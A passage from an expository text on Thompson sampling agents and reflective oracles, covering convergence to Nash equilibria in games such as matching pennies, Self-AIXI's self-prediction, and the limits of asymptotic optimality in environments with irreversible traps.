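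The theorem covers every computable game with finitely many actions and observations, including games that never repeat and games in which players hide information from each other. The players may have different priors and discount functions, and they may draw new samples at different times. They do not have to model each other explicitly as players.

In earlier sections, the players' learning caused difficulties because their hypotheses didn't account for it. Here it is part of the environment, as Ortega and Braun suggested it would be for an agent with a correct model. Most of the difficulty is now in constructing the class of environments.

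### Two samplers in matching pennies

Leike applies the theorem to two samplers playing matching pennies for rewards of 1 and 0. Each player can secure an average of 1/2 by tossing a coin, so the value of its best response is always at least 1/2. Once both play ε-best responses, each has a value above 1/2 − ε. Their rewards add up to 1 in every round, so if they discount in the same way, neither can have a value above 1/2 + ε.

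This limits how predictable either player can be. Suppose player 1 showed heads with probability 0.6 in every round. A best response would win 60% of the time, so player 2 would win at least 55% if it played a 0.05-best response. Player 1 would then win at most 45%. It could have won 50% by tossing a coin, so it would not be playing a 0.05-best response. Leike concludes that both players end up showing heads with probability close to one half most of the time.

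The players may still be predictable in a few rounds, because each round contributes little to the value. With γ = 0.99, player 1 could show heads ten times in a row with certainty, and player 2 would gain less than 0.05 from knowing this in advance. A smaller ε allows fewer such rounds, and the theorem eventually applies to every ε.

In Ortega and Braun's simulations, by contrast, the samplers' beliefs approached one half, but their probabilities of showing heads kept swinging widely. Neither player could exploit the other's swings, because each assumed that the other's strategy was fixed. Some hypotheses in the much larger class used here describe a player whose choices swing in exactly this way. A sampler can therefore learn to exploit the pattern, and play can settle only when no such pattern is worth exploiting.

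### Sampling from the prior and computing the strategy

A Thompson sampler's prior weights must add up to one, because the agent has to draw one particular environment. If the weights add up to 0.8, one draw in five produces nothing, and the algorithm does not specify what the agent should do next. The Bayes-optimal players in the previous section did not have to meet this condition, because they needed only a prediction for the next round and the oracle could fill in any missing probability.

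Rescaling the weights is not always possible. Wyeth and colleagues explain that a program may be able to approximate the weights only from below, as with the usual prior that favours short programs. It then cannot compute how much weight is missing. The oracle could complete each weight separately, but the completed weights might not add up to one either. Wyeth and colleagues therefore assume a prior whose weights add up to one and that a program can compute to any chosen accuracy. For example, the programs can be numbered and given weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.

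With such priors and a suitable oracle, the samplers' strategies are limit-computable. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein compare a program for a limit-computable quantity to an anytime algorithm, which gives a provisional answer whenever its user stops it, but with no bound on the error. For example, a program estimating the probability with which a player should show heads might give 0.7 after an hour and 0.2 after a day, with no indication of whether another large change will follow. The convergence theorem is about players who use the limits of such estimates, and does not establish that players who stop the computation after a fixed time will approach an equilibrium.

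Leike compares the result to Claude Shannon's 1950 paper on computer chess. Shannon's full search was far too slow to run, but it contained the main idea behind the program that beat Garry Kasparov decades later. Whether reflective oracles will similarly lead to practical algorithms is still an open question.

### Agents that predict their own actions

Even after drawing an environment, a sampler has to find the optimal policy for it, which can require a long search through possible futures. Self-AIXI, an agent that Catt and co-authors proposed in 2023, avoids this search. It predicts its own future actions the same way it predicts the environment, and takes the action with the highest value, assuming it will then act as predicted.

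Suppose there is no discounting, and an agent can either take a reward of 0.7 now or wait one round and then get 1 if it takes the right action and 0 otherwise. A planner would wait, because it can rely on taking the right action next. A self-predicting agent that gives itself only a 60% chance of taking the right action values waiting at 0.6, so it takes the 0.7.

Such an agent needs a grain of truth about itself, meaning that the strategies it considers when predicting its own actions must include the one it actually follows. Wyeth and colleagues prove that reflective oracles make this possible, but not that the agent will eventually act like a Bayes-optimal one. The 2023 results suggest that it might, but they rely on a further condition that nobody has shown to hold for any particular set of strategies and environments. If it did, it would presumably share the Bayes-optimal agent's failure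 to explore.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and Leike and colleagues think that concrete rates are probably impossible for such large classes. With prior weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the 50th environment has a weight of about one in 10¹⁵. If that environment is the true one and the early evidence does not favour it, the agent may need about 10¹⁵ draws to first sample it, and each draw lasts at least 22 rounds in the first example above. The theorem also allows the agent to behave arbitrarily badly for any finite period.

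This guarantee fits poorly with discounting. At γ = 0.9, a reward 100 rounds from now counts for less than 0.003% of the same reward now, so an agent with this discount factor would care very little at the start about how well it plays after convergence.

The theorem also does not determine which equilibrium the players reach. Leike points out that two Thompson samplers may not learn to cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, because permanent defection is also a Nash equilibrium. The outcome depends on their priors and random draws.

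The players may also respond badly in situations that never arise. If they know the game and each other's programs, the oracle lets them play a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which every strategy is a best response after every possible history. Thompson samplers get a weaker result, which Leike considers unavoidable because players cannot learn about parts of an unknown game that they never reach.

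### Mistakes that cannot be undone

The most serious limitation concerns environments with traps. Suppose an agent with discount factor γ = 0.9 earns a reward of 0.9 in every round that it stays where it is. It could instead go through a one-way door, which leads to a reward of 1 forever with probability 0.01 and to 0 forever with probability 0.99. A Bayes-optimal agent never goes through the door, because staying earns 0.9 per round and leaving earns an expected 0.01 per round.

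A sampler draws the favourable hypothesis once in 100 draws on average. It gets no evidence against that hypothesis until it opens the door, so with probability one it eventually goes through. In 99% of cases it then gets zero reward forever, but it is still optimal by the definition above because every action gives the same reward.

This agent's willingness to test an unlikely hypothesis ruins it, but the same willingness rescued player 2 in matching pennies. In both cases the prior gave disaster a high probability. The danger was imaginary in matching pennies and is probably real behind the door, but an agent can find out only by taking the risk.

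Any other asymptotically optimal agent faces the same dilemma, because an apparent trap might contain a larger reward. Leike states it in words suggested by the philosopher Toby Ord: "Either the agent gets caught in a trap or it is not asymptotically optimal." This also applies to BayesExp, which follows a Bayes-optimal policy except when it expects to learn enough from a period of pure exploration. Thompson sampling explores more selectively than BayesExp, since it tries only policies that would be optimal under some hypothesis, but it can still get caught in a trap.

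Leike and colleagues proved that an asymptotically optimal sampler's regret against the best policy for the true environment grows more slowly than time if the agent can recover from its mistakes and the discounting meets some conditions. Their recoverability condition is very strong when discounting is geometric. Suppose a mistake always takes ten rounds without reward to undo. At γ = 0.9, those ten rounds make up 65% of the agent's remaining value, however late the mistake happens, so the environment does not count as recoverable. It can count as recoverable if the agent's effective horizon grows over time, since ten rounds then make up a shrinking share of the remaining value.

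In a game, another player can be the trap. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, the opponent might cooperate until the first defection and then defect forever. A sampler that also considers a more forgiving opponent possible will eventually defect, which permanently ends cooperation and leaves both players worse off. Their strategies are then best responses to each other, so the theorem's conclusion holds.
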